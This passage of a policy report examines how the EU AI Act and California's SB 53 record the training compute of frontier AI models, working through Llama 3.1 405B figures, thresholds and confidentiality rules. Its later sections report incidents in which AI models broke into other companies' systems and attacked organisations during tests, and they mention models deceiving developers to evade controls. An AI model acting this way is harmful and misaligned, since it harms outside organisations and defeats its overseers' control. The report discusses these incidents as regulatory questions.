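The EU total is somewhat broader than final-run compute because it includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, but it leaves out the experiments and failed runs that probably account for much of a developer's R&D compute. A developer could triple the compute it uses for experiments without changing the reported figure, unless the experiments led it to train the next model with more compute.

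The Act's scope helps explain the omission. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says that the law generally "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model's release. Some duties, including the duty to document training, do apply during development, but they concern a particular model that a company intends to put on the market.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and never releases it. It then uses 10^25 operations to generate private training data with that model, and 3 × 10^25 to train a smaller one that it sells. The smaller model's total is 4 × 10^25, one sixth of the 2.4 × 10^26 operations the company used for the two models.

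The larger model might need its own record, depending on how the company uses it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can count as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. It is debatable whether a model qualifies if it produces training data for a product or only helps staff with research.

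The exclusions also make companies' compute totals harder to compare. The guidelines list compute that developers "need not" include but still may, so two companies could do identical work and report different totals without breaking the rules. Researchers would have to read each company's description of its method to find out what it counted.

### Counting the compute of Llama 3.1 405B

Developers can estimate training compute from the model's architecture or from the hardware they used. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, to make both estimates.

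The architecture method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of the six are for the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and four are for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gave 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

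6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

The hardware method multiplies the time the chips ran by their theoretical peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that speed they achieved. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at the 16-bit precision Meta used. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43%, depending on the setup, with 41% for a typical configuration on about 16,000 chips:

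(3.084 × 10^7 hours) × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 operations

The hardware estimate is 19% higher. With 38% utilisation the difference would be 10%, and with 43% it would be 25%.

Part of the gap comes from time when the chips were reserved but not training. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and reported effective training time of just over 90%. If the chip-hours include the pauses, and Meta measured utilisation only while the run was going well, multiplying the two overstates the total.

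The architecture formula also gives a slightly low figure because it omits the operations that relate each token to earlier ones. These add about 4% for a model of Llama's size trained mostly on 8,192-token passages. Correcting for both effects gives about 3.9 × 10^25 by architecture and 4.1 × 10^25 by hardware. The chip-hours may also include some work after pre-training, which would explain the remaining difference.

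The operations the formula leaves out matter more for models trained on very long passages, because their number per token grows with the passage's length. The European Commission treats them as negligible when the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the passage, which is true of practically every language model. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 scaling study the Commission cites, compared one twelfth of the passage's length with the model's width instead of its number of parameters. By that stricter test, the formula becomes unreliable for passages of around 200,000 tokens in a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384.

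A change in numerical precision can also distort trends in reported compute. Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, however many bits it uses. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A developer that switched to 8-bit training could therefore double its reported compute with the same chips running for the same time, even though each operation is less precise.

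On the form, Meta's figures would become 4.1 × 10^11 parameters, 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 1 × 10^6 H100-days. The AI Office could check the compute figure against the parameter and token counts, which give 3.9 × 10^25 operations. The chip-days are a much weaker check, because rounding 1.285 million down to one million, as the form allows, cuts the hardware estimate from 4.5 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^25. The form has no separate field for utilisation, so the AI Office would have to find it in the description of the method.

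The chips would have used at most about 22,000 megawatt-hours of energy, since each has a peak power of 700 watts, according to Meta's model card. This figure excludes cooling and the rest of the data centre.

### The 30% margin

Developers may use any method if they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the number they report. For a reported 3.8 × 10^25, the true figure can be between about 2.7 and 4.9 × 10^25, a range that easily covers all the hardware estimates based on Meta's own utilisation. Assuming 50% utilisation, as the European Commission does in a worked example for a much smaller model, would give 5.5 × 10^25 for Llama. The architecture estimate is 31% below that, just outside the margin. A developer that uses the hardware method therefore has to measure its utilisation or estimate it well.

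A 30% margin is reasonable for deciding whether a model has passed a threshold, but imprecise for measuring growth. Suppose a developer reports that its new model took twice as much compute as its last one. If the first report was 30% too low and the second 30% too high, the true increase was only 8%. If the errors were reversed, compute grew by a factor of 3.7. These are extreme cases, and a developer that used the same method both times would probably make similar errors, which would largely cancel out. Comparisons are less reliable when a developer changes its method, or when researchers combine figures from several developers.

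The definition of a model also affects any data series built from these records. Under the guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the same developer does to it afterwards. A company that trains one base model and releases three improved versions over a year might therefore have a single record with a growing compute total. Researchers would need the old versions of the documentation to see when the compute was added.

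### The notification duty above 10^25 operations

If a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and therefore classifies it as a model with systemic risk. This threshold is one tenth of the American threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the EU threshold.

The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Companies allocate chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. A company planning a run of 4 × 10^25 operations would have to give notice before the run produced anything. A company planning 9 × 10^24 would not have to give notice, but it would have to keep monitoring the total, since a further 2 × 10^24 operations of training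 would take the model past the threshold.

According to the guidelines, the notification should include the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the developer estimated it. Two successive notifications would therefore show how much compute had grown, which the proposed US notices would not. But an early notification gives only the planned compute. If the developer later shortens or extends the run, the corrected total belongs in the model's documentation, and the guidelines don't describe a second notification to report it.

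A developer whose model passes the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission wants such arguments to include actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the number of parameters and the training techniques. A notification that disputes the classification could therefore contain more research data than an ordinary one.

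The threshold may change, because the Commission can adjust it. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and ranked energy reporting lower. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Dozens of models were expected to pass the current threshold in the coming months.

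A higher threshold would reduce the number of notifications. It could also make the compute figures documented before and after the change inconsistent. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would usually no longer be classified as having systemic risk, and its training compute would then include only operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. Its documented figure could therefore be lower even though its training had not changed.

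### How a model helps to develop other models

Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter have to write a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. Under Measure 7.1, the report has to describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This is the closest that EU law or the Code comes to making developers record how much they use AI in research.

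The measure requires a description but does not set a unit of measurement. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that it does not specify which facts about internal use developers must disclose. One company might write that its staff use the model for coding and for generating training data. Another might give the number of tokens its research agents process each week. Both would have described the model's use, but only the second description could be used in an attribution study, and only if the company kept reporting the figure in the same form.

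Charnock and colleagues suggest facts that would make such descriptions more precise. Developers could report how long models usually work without human direction and what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. They could also report what share of the compute used to run models internally goes to models doing sensitive work such as AI research, averaged over the previous month and measured in operations, chip-hours or tokens. This last figure would be particularly useful for separating AI labour from other R&D compute. Developers would also need to report the total, because the share could stay at 40% while the company's total use of its models doubled.

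### The inputs with no field

Neither Annex XI nor the form has a field for research staff, research spending or R&D compute, so developers do not have to record how they divide R&D compute between experiments, final runs and AI agents. Of the five inputs, only final-run compute has its own figure, which includes the compute used to generate some synthetic data and may include compute for later training.

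A few descriptive fields might contain hints about AI's role. Developers have to explain how they obtained their training data, including the models and methods they used to generate synthetic data. The recommended length for this answer, which also covers data from people and other companies, is 300 words. A good answer could show that AI produced part of the training data, but probably not how much this sped up the research.

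Signatories also promise to give the AI Office additional information that it needs for its tasks under the Act. The office could therefore ask a company about staff or experiments, but only if it could connect the question to one of those tasks.

The 2026 amendments added none of the missing fields. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, mainly delays and simplifies the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in biometrics. Its simplified documentation for smaller companies also concerns those systems. It does not change Annex XI or the articles on the 10^25 threshold, the notification duty and model documentation.

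The amendments replaced only one paragraph in the chapter on general-purpose models, which covers how the Commission monitors and assesses codes of practice. The new paragraph drops the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission keeps its power to lay down methods for measuring and calculating what Annex XI requires. It could use that power to set a single way of counting compute in the documentation, which would remove many of the differences between companies' figures without adding any fields to it.

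## Who can read the EU records, and what has come out since August 2025

Developers keep most of the compute figures they record under the AI Act and have to hand them over only if the AI Office requests them. The main exception is the compute estimate in the notification for models with systemic risk, which developers must send to the Commission without being asked.

### Who gets the compute and energy figures

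The Model Documentation Form has columns of boxes showing which readers each item is for. The table adds the public, which has no column.

| Reader | Compute and energy items | How the reader gets them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Training compute, training time, training energy, compute used to run the model | On request |
| National authorities | The same items, with less precise figures for training compute and time | Through a request by the AI Office |
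| Companies that build on the model | None | |
| The public | None | |

Companies that build products on a model receive documentation from its developer without having to ask. It includes the architecture and a range for the number of parameters but not the training compute, so a researcher who became a customer to see the documentation would not find that figure in it. Companies can request more information if they need it to understand what the model can do or to comply with the Act, and signatories of the Code of Practice normally have 14 days to reply.

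A request from the AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose. According to Oliver and Bommasani, it can cover only items "strictly necessary" for the office's tasks at the time of the request, which seems to rule out collecting figures in case they prove useful later. National authorities must show the same necessity. The main example is an authority checking a high-risk AI system that one company has built on another company's model.

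Signatories answer requests with the latest version of their documentation. An official who wanted to see how a model's compute total had grown since release would also have to ask for the older versions and justify needing them.

### Whether research is a valid purpose

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. The article does not list research or statistics as purposes for a request, so an official could not ask ten companies for their compute totals simply to study what drives AI progress.

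The AI Office might still have a legitimate reason to collect much the same data. The European Commission has said that the office continuously monitors technological developments. To review the 10^25 threshold, officials would want to know how much compute recent models took and how capable they were. Loss of control is one of the systemic risks that developers must address, so the office could argue that it needs to know how much AI research a developer has handed over to AI. Both arguments are untested, and the second would justify questions about one developer's risk assessment more easily than a survey of the whole industry.

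### Article 78 and the scientific panel

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. They must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. They must also secure the data against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

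Deletion could make growth in compute harder to measure. If the AI Office obtained a compute figure in 2026 to check one model's documentation, it might no longer have that figure when it examined the model's successor in 2028. A developer that had signed the Code would still have its own copy.

The article does not expressly forbid publishing statistics. The Commission could probably publish the combined training compute of 20 developers without revealing any one company's figure. If the total covered only two developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

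The scientific panel is the closest the Act comes to giving independent researchers access. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel has 60 independent experts and had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. It helps develop ways of evaluating models, advises on which ones have systemic risk, and can alert the AI Office to dangers.

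Panel members cannot open developers' files themselves, but they can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its tasks. The Commission decides whether to make the request. It can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. In both cases, members must keep what they learn confidential. A member could therefore be well qualified to do an attribution study and have seen some of the necessary figures, but be unable to publish them.

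The AI Act has no procedure for giving other researchers access to the records, unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, which has one for giving approved researchers data from very large online platforms.

Researchers could request records under the EU's general law on access to documents, which covers documents the Commission has received from companies as well as those it has written. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A request would also fail for any record that the Commission has never asked the developer to hand over. Notifications of models with systemic risk would be better to request, since the Commission should already have them.

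The AI Office consults outsiders about its methods. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk. Researchers who take part might influence what the office measures, but the invitation does not offer them developers' compute records.

### The public summary of training content

Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training data, even if the model is open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to post the summary on their websites by the time the model reaches the EU market. Developers of older models have until August 2027, the same deadline as for the rest of the documentation.

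The template has no field for compute or energy because the Act requires a summary of the "content" used for training. Its closest measure of scale is the amount of each type of data, which developers report in one of three bands.

| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
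| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The middle band for text covers a ten-thousandfold range. The highest band has no upper limit, so it would include both the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and a successor trained on ten times as much text.

A company that builds on the model could estimate its training compute by combining this band with the range it receives for the number of parameters. For a model like Llama, it would know that there were at least 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Multiplying these together and then by six gives a minimum of 6 × 10^24 operations, less than a sixth of the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta's exact figures imply. The company could not calculate a maximum, and the minimum would be wrong for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many recent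 ones do.

Developers say more about where their data came from. They have to name the largest public datasets, describe the websites they collected data from, and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. For data licensed from rights holders, they only have to say that they used it and whether it was text, images or something else.

Some of these details could help with an attribution study:

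- The date when the developer last collected training data, together with the release date, gives a rough idea of when training took place.
- If a model is a modified version of an earlier one, the developer has to name the earlier model. Researchers can then avoid counting the same initial training run twice.
- Developers must disclose whether they trained the model on data that AI had generated, and name the models that generated it if those are on the market. If they used an unreleased model of their own, they have to provide some information about it.

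The item on AI-generated data is the only one that directly concerns AI's role in making new AI. It does not include the amount, so a developer that went from 5% AI-generated data to 50% would answer "yes" both times. It also leaves out the use of AI to clean or label data, which may save researchers a lot of work.

Developers that keep training a model on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner after a major change, and link to older versions. Researchers could therefore follow changes over time if companies publish the summaries. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that by August 2026, a year after the duty began, many companies had published only sketchy information or none.

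### The first year, August 2025 to August 2026

When the duties took effect in August 2025, the Commission's list of signatories to the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Neither had promised to use the form's units and rounding, so a comparison of American developers might lack consistent figures for two of the largest.

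The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists these powers as requesting documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation, ordering corrective measures, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission also has to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, though it may protect trade secrets (Article 52(6), reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). No list appears to be public as of early December 2026.

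Even a list of names would help researchers estimate how many models pass 10^25 operations each year and see which companies trained them. Most models on the list would probably have passed that threshold, but some might not have, because the Commission can also designate smaller ones. In February 2026 it gave low priority to the criteria for such designations, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). That does not explain the missing list, since models above the threshold qualify without those criteria.

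Trade secrecy could justify leaving out models that developers notified before release, because naming them would reveal unannounced products. That justification is much weaker for models that anyone can already use. Yet in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

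### What the Commission has requested since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, described them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

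The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models, but not all, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. The questions for these developers covered:

- how they protect models from theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
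- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published their training summaries, how they comply with copyright rules.

None of the public accounts mentions a question about compute, though the office may still have asked one. Mätzler infers from the requests that the office expects companies to have drafted their documentation and checked whether their models have systemic risk. A company normally needs to know its training compute for both tasks.

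The Commission's next requests concerned security incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the news agency dpa-AFX (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). In November it sent further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the companies' changes to their safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

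Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The case could affect what the AI Office can ask about research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act has an exemption for research, but developers must still assess systemic risks that arise during development. If the Commission establishes that this duty covers events inside a laboratory, it will have a better basis for asking how developers use unreleased models, possibly including their use in AI research. If it fails, companies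 will have a stronger reason to refuse to answer.

The Commission does not appear to have released any aggregate figures from developers' records or notifications, not even the number of models above the threshold. Its Joint Research Centre published six expert reports on classifying general-purpose models, including one on compute thresholds. But the experts worked on them between September 2024 and June 2025, according to the JRC (2025), so they could not have used data reported under duties that began in August 2025.

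### The arguments over secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that disclosure would help competitors. In its notice on the training summary, the European Commission wrote that it had tried to give the public useful information while protecting how companies select data and train models, so developers do not have to disclose the exact mix of their data. A full compute record could be sensitive for the same reason, because together with the model's size and test scores, it would show rivals how efficient a developer's methods were.

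Security is a good reason to protect the documentation as a whole, because a collection of many developers' architectures, training methods and design decisions would attract spies. Security is a weaker reason to withhold a single compute total, which would do little to help someone steal a model or copy its training. Meta chose to publish more than that about Llama 3.1 405B, although a company that releases its model's weights has less to hide than one that sells access.

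The European Commission says that the public training summaries can help academics evaluate a model's limitations and potential harms. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation in whole or in part, but does not require them to.

Another objection is that outsiders cannot check confidential figures. In November 2026, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter whose supporters included the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk reports that the groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. Verification would make the records more reliable but would not open them to researchers, because officials could do it in private.

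The threat of fines already gives companies some reason to be accurate. Cornelißen notes that the Commission can fine a developer for a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request. No such penalty applies to a figure that the developer keeps on file but nobody has requested.

### How the EU rules score

The table separates what officials can obtain from what developers have to publish. The AI Office entries include commitments in the Code that apply only to signatories.

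| What a study needs | What the AI Office can obtain | What every developer must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Final-run compute | Training total, to two significant figures | Only broad bands for data size |
| R&D compute, split by use | No field | Nothing |
| Research staff | No field | Nothing |
| Research spending | No field | Nothing |
| AI use in research | A description without units, for models with systemic risk | Whether AI generated training data, and which models did |
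| Dated capability scores | Test results for models with systemic risk | Release date, but no scores |

EU reporting is more consistent than US reporting was, because the EU has detailed rules for what counts as training compute. The 30% margin and the optional items still limit comparisons between companies. The records also cover Chinese developers that sell in the EU. Companies add entries when they release or update models, so a developer that trained several models for internal use might add none for a year.

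The EU rules don't give outside researchers access to the records, but officials could still study them. On 16 November 2026 the AI Office presented a review of technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum, and Uuk reports that it covered the automation of AI research and development. There is no public sign that the office used developers' compute records for the review.

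## California's frontier transparency law in its first year, 2026

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in 2026. Developers of the largest models must publish a report with each new model. The larger of these developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These duties apply to companies based on how much compute they use for training, but the law does not require them to disclose the amount.

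### Which developers the law covers

The enacted text, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The proposed US rule had left unclear whether developers should add these stages together.

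California's one-sentence counting rule leaves out much of what the EU guidelines settle, including how to treat synthetic data, whether to count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, and which ways of estimating the total are acceptable. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on initial training, 6 × 10^24 on updating the model during reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 on generating the attempts it learns from. The total is 1.16 × 10^26 with the attempts and 9.6 × 10^25 without them. The lower figure is under the law's 10^26 threshold, so the developer could argue that the law does not cover the model.

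A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute. This seems to exclude a start-up that downloads another company's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute.

A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that earned $300 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026 would take on the extra duties only in 2027. Researchers comparing companies would therefore have records that start in different years for reasons unrelated to the research.

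Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

### What developers have to publish

A large frontier developer's safety framework describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels that would make a model dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. Researchers can learn about a company's procedures from its framework, but the company could keep the same framework while its compute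 grew tenfold.

The transparency report is due by the time a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must give:

- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use

Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took under their frameworks. A developer can put all of this in its system card, which describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

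A system card can therefore comply with the law without giving the number of operations, the training time, the hardware, the energy used, the company's R&D compute, its research staff or its use of AI in research. A smaller frontier developer could meet the requirement with half a page stating, for example, that its model came out on 3 March, writes text in 40 languages, is meant for office work, and may not be used by anyone under 18.

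Developers may publish more than SB 53 requires, and the law encourages them to follow industry best practice. Shortly before the bill passed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the level of detail in model cards varies widely between developers. SB 53 sets a minimum for a few items but otherwise allows this variation to continue. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic argued that without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to disclose less. By the same reasoning, a company that voluntarily publishes a compute figure could omit it from its next system card.

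Voluntary figures also come with less assurance of accuracy. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A wrong figure for training compute would usually violate neither rule. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can fine a developer for giving a false figure in reply to a request.

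Some developers publish figures on AI's role in their research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's August 2026 report that AI systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days. Researchers cannot compare these figures because Anthropic reported a share of work and OpenAI reported the length of tasks. SB 53 does not set a common measure for companies to report.

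### What the threshold tells outsiders

SB 53 does not require the companies it covers to register with the state or announce that they have passed 10^26 operations, and the transparency report has no field for this. If a developer publishes system cards for all its models, readers may be unable to tell which ones the law required. When a company confirms that a model is a frontier model, outsiders learn that its training took more than 10^26 operations, but not how many more.

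By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. It must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the definitions apply, and take account of input from academics, industry and others. The law gives the department no power to demand compute figures, so it may have to recommend a new compute threshold using the same outside estimates as everyone else.

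A fixed threshold would also make the sample of models less representative over time. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, an article from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, warns that the law will miss new models that are just as powerful but need less compute, while still covering older, inefficient ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continues, a developer could match a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations two years later with only 2.5 × 10^25. The newer model would be far below California's threshold, though still above the EU's. An attribution study would then lose the models that show most clearly how much training methods have improved.

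The revenue test excludes more of them. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, another technology trade group, objected to the test in a joint letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. They cited DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model and quoted the governor's expert group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on general properties of companies, such as their size. The legislature kept the test, which spares smaller companies much of the paperwork. It also limits the data available for research, because the state gets no internal-use summaries from small developers, however advanced their models are.

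### The summaries that stay with the state

Internal use is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released. A transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, so it does not cover a model that stays inside the company. Giving a model to an outside party mainly for testing or development does not count as making it available.

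Every three months, large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company can follow another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office in writing.

The law does not specify what a summary should contain. Charnock and colleagues' proposals for internal-use reports would help fill that gap. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

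AI that speeds up research is not a catastrophic risk under this definition. A developer that thought faster research made a loss of control more likely might discuss it, but one whose assessment found no such danger could leave it out, even if AI did half of its research. The summaries may still contain useful information on what unreleased models can do and how companies use them, but the law does not ensure this.

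The Office must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which people can request state documents. The law lets the Office and the Attorney General share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It doesn't list internal-use summaries among the documents they can share, so legislators may never see them.

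California's constitution requires the legislature to give a reason in any law that restricts access to public records. The legislature's reason for this secrecy is that releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to protect a description of how a model got around its safeguards, but a much weaker one for withholding an industry-wide total, such as how many companies use unreleased models for research.

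### How public disclosure dropped out of the bill

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made assessments of internal use public. The bill was a second attempt by Senator Scott Wiener, whose SB 1047 had passed the legislature in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and given the public redacted copies of companies' records. If a model caused serious harm, the fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the compute used to train it, so the state would have had to learn that cost before setting a fine.

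Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and appointed a group of experts. In their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues cited tobacco companies' hiding of their own research linking smoking to cancer as a reason to give both policymakers and external experts access to what AI companies know about their models' risks.

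Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow that advice. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the new version as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this version would have required large developers to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report for each released model, and to publicly disclose risk assessments of models they used internally. The committee approved the bill by ten votes to none.

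The decisive amendments came on 5 September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that a series of changes had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. One took internal-use assessments out of the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services. Others:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
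- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- limited some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm

When Newsom signed the bill, Winshell (2025) similarly reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it.

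The trade groups still objected to the quarterly summaries, calling them unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from the Office. They cited the experts' report, which advised care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities. But the passage they quoted also says that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security, so it better supports withholding part of an assessment than withholding all of it.

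This was a limited loss for attribution studies. Published assessments could have shown roughly when companies began using particular unreleased models and what those models could do, which would have helped with the problem of dating progress by public releases. But the assessments would have been about risk, and nothing in the committee's account suggests that they would have had to include compute, staff or spending.

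### Redactions and the reports due in 2027

Under SB 53, developers may redact the documents they publish as necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

These rules help researchers only with information that a developer included in the document. If a company wrote its training compute in a system card and then redacted it, readers would see that the figure existed and learn the company's reason for hiding it. But no rule requires the figure, so the company can leave it out, and SB 53 then doesn't require it to justify the omission or keep a record.

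The trade groups would have preferred to replace the redaction rules with a blanket exemption for confidential information, which would have kept readers from seeing even where information was withheld.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the Office to publish the report as well. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on whistleblowers' complaints.

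Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries, so the Office does not even have to disclose how many it received. The incident reports may be the closest substitute, since developers must state in them whether each incident was associated with internal use, and the Office could publish a yearly count of those that were. A rising count might mean that companies were using AI more, that the models were behaving worse, or that staff were better at noticing problems.

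### Disputes and proposed changes in 2026

The count may also miss important incidents. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, published by the local news site Mission Local). Wiener argued that Newsom had been wrong to reject SB 1047 in favour of a narrower law.

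The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the state's answer. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. If a model breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident may fit none of these categories. The dispute was about the law's scope and did not establish that OpenAI had broken the law.

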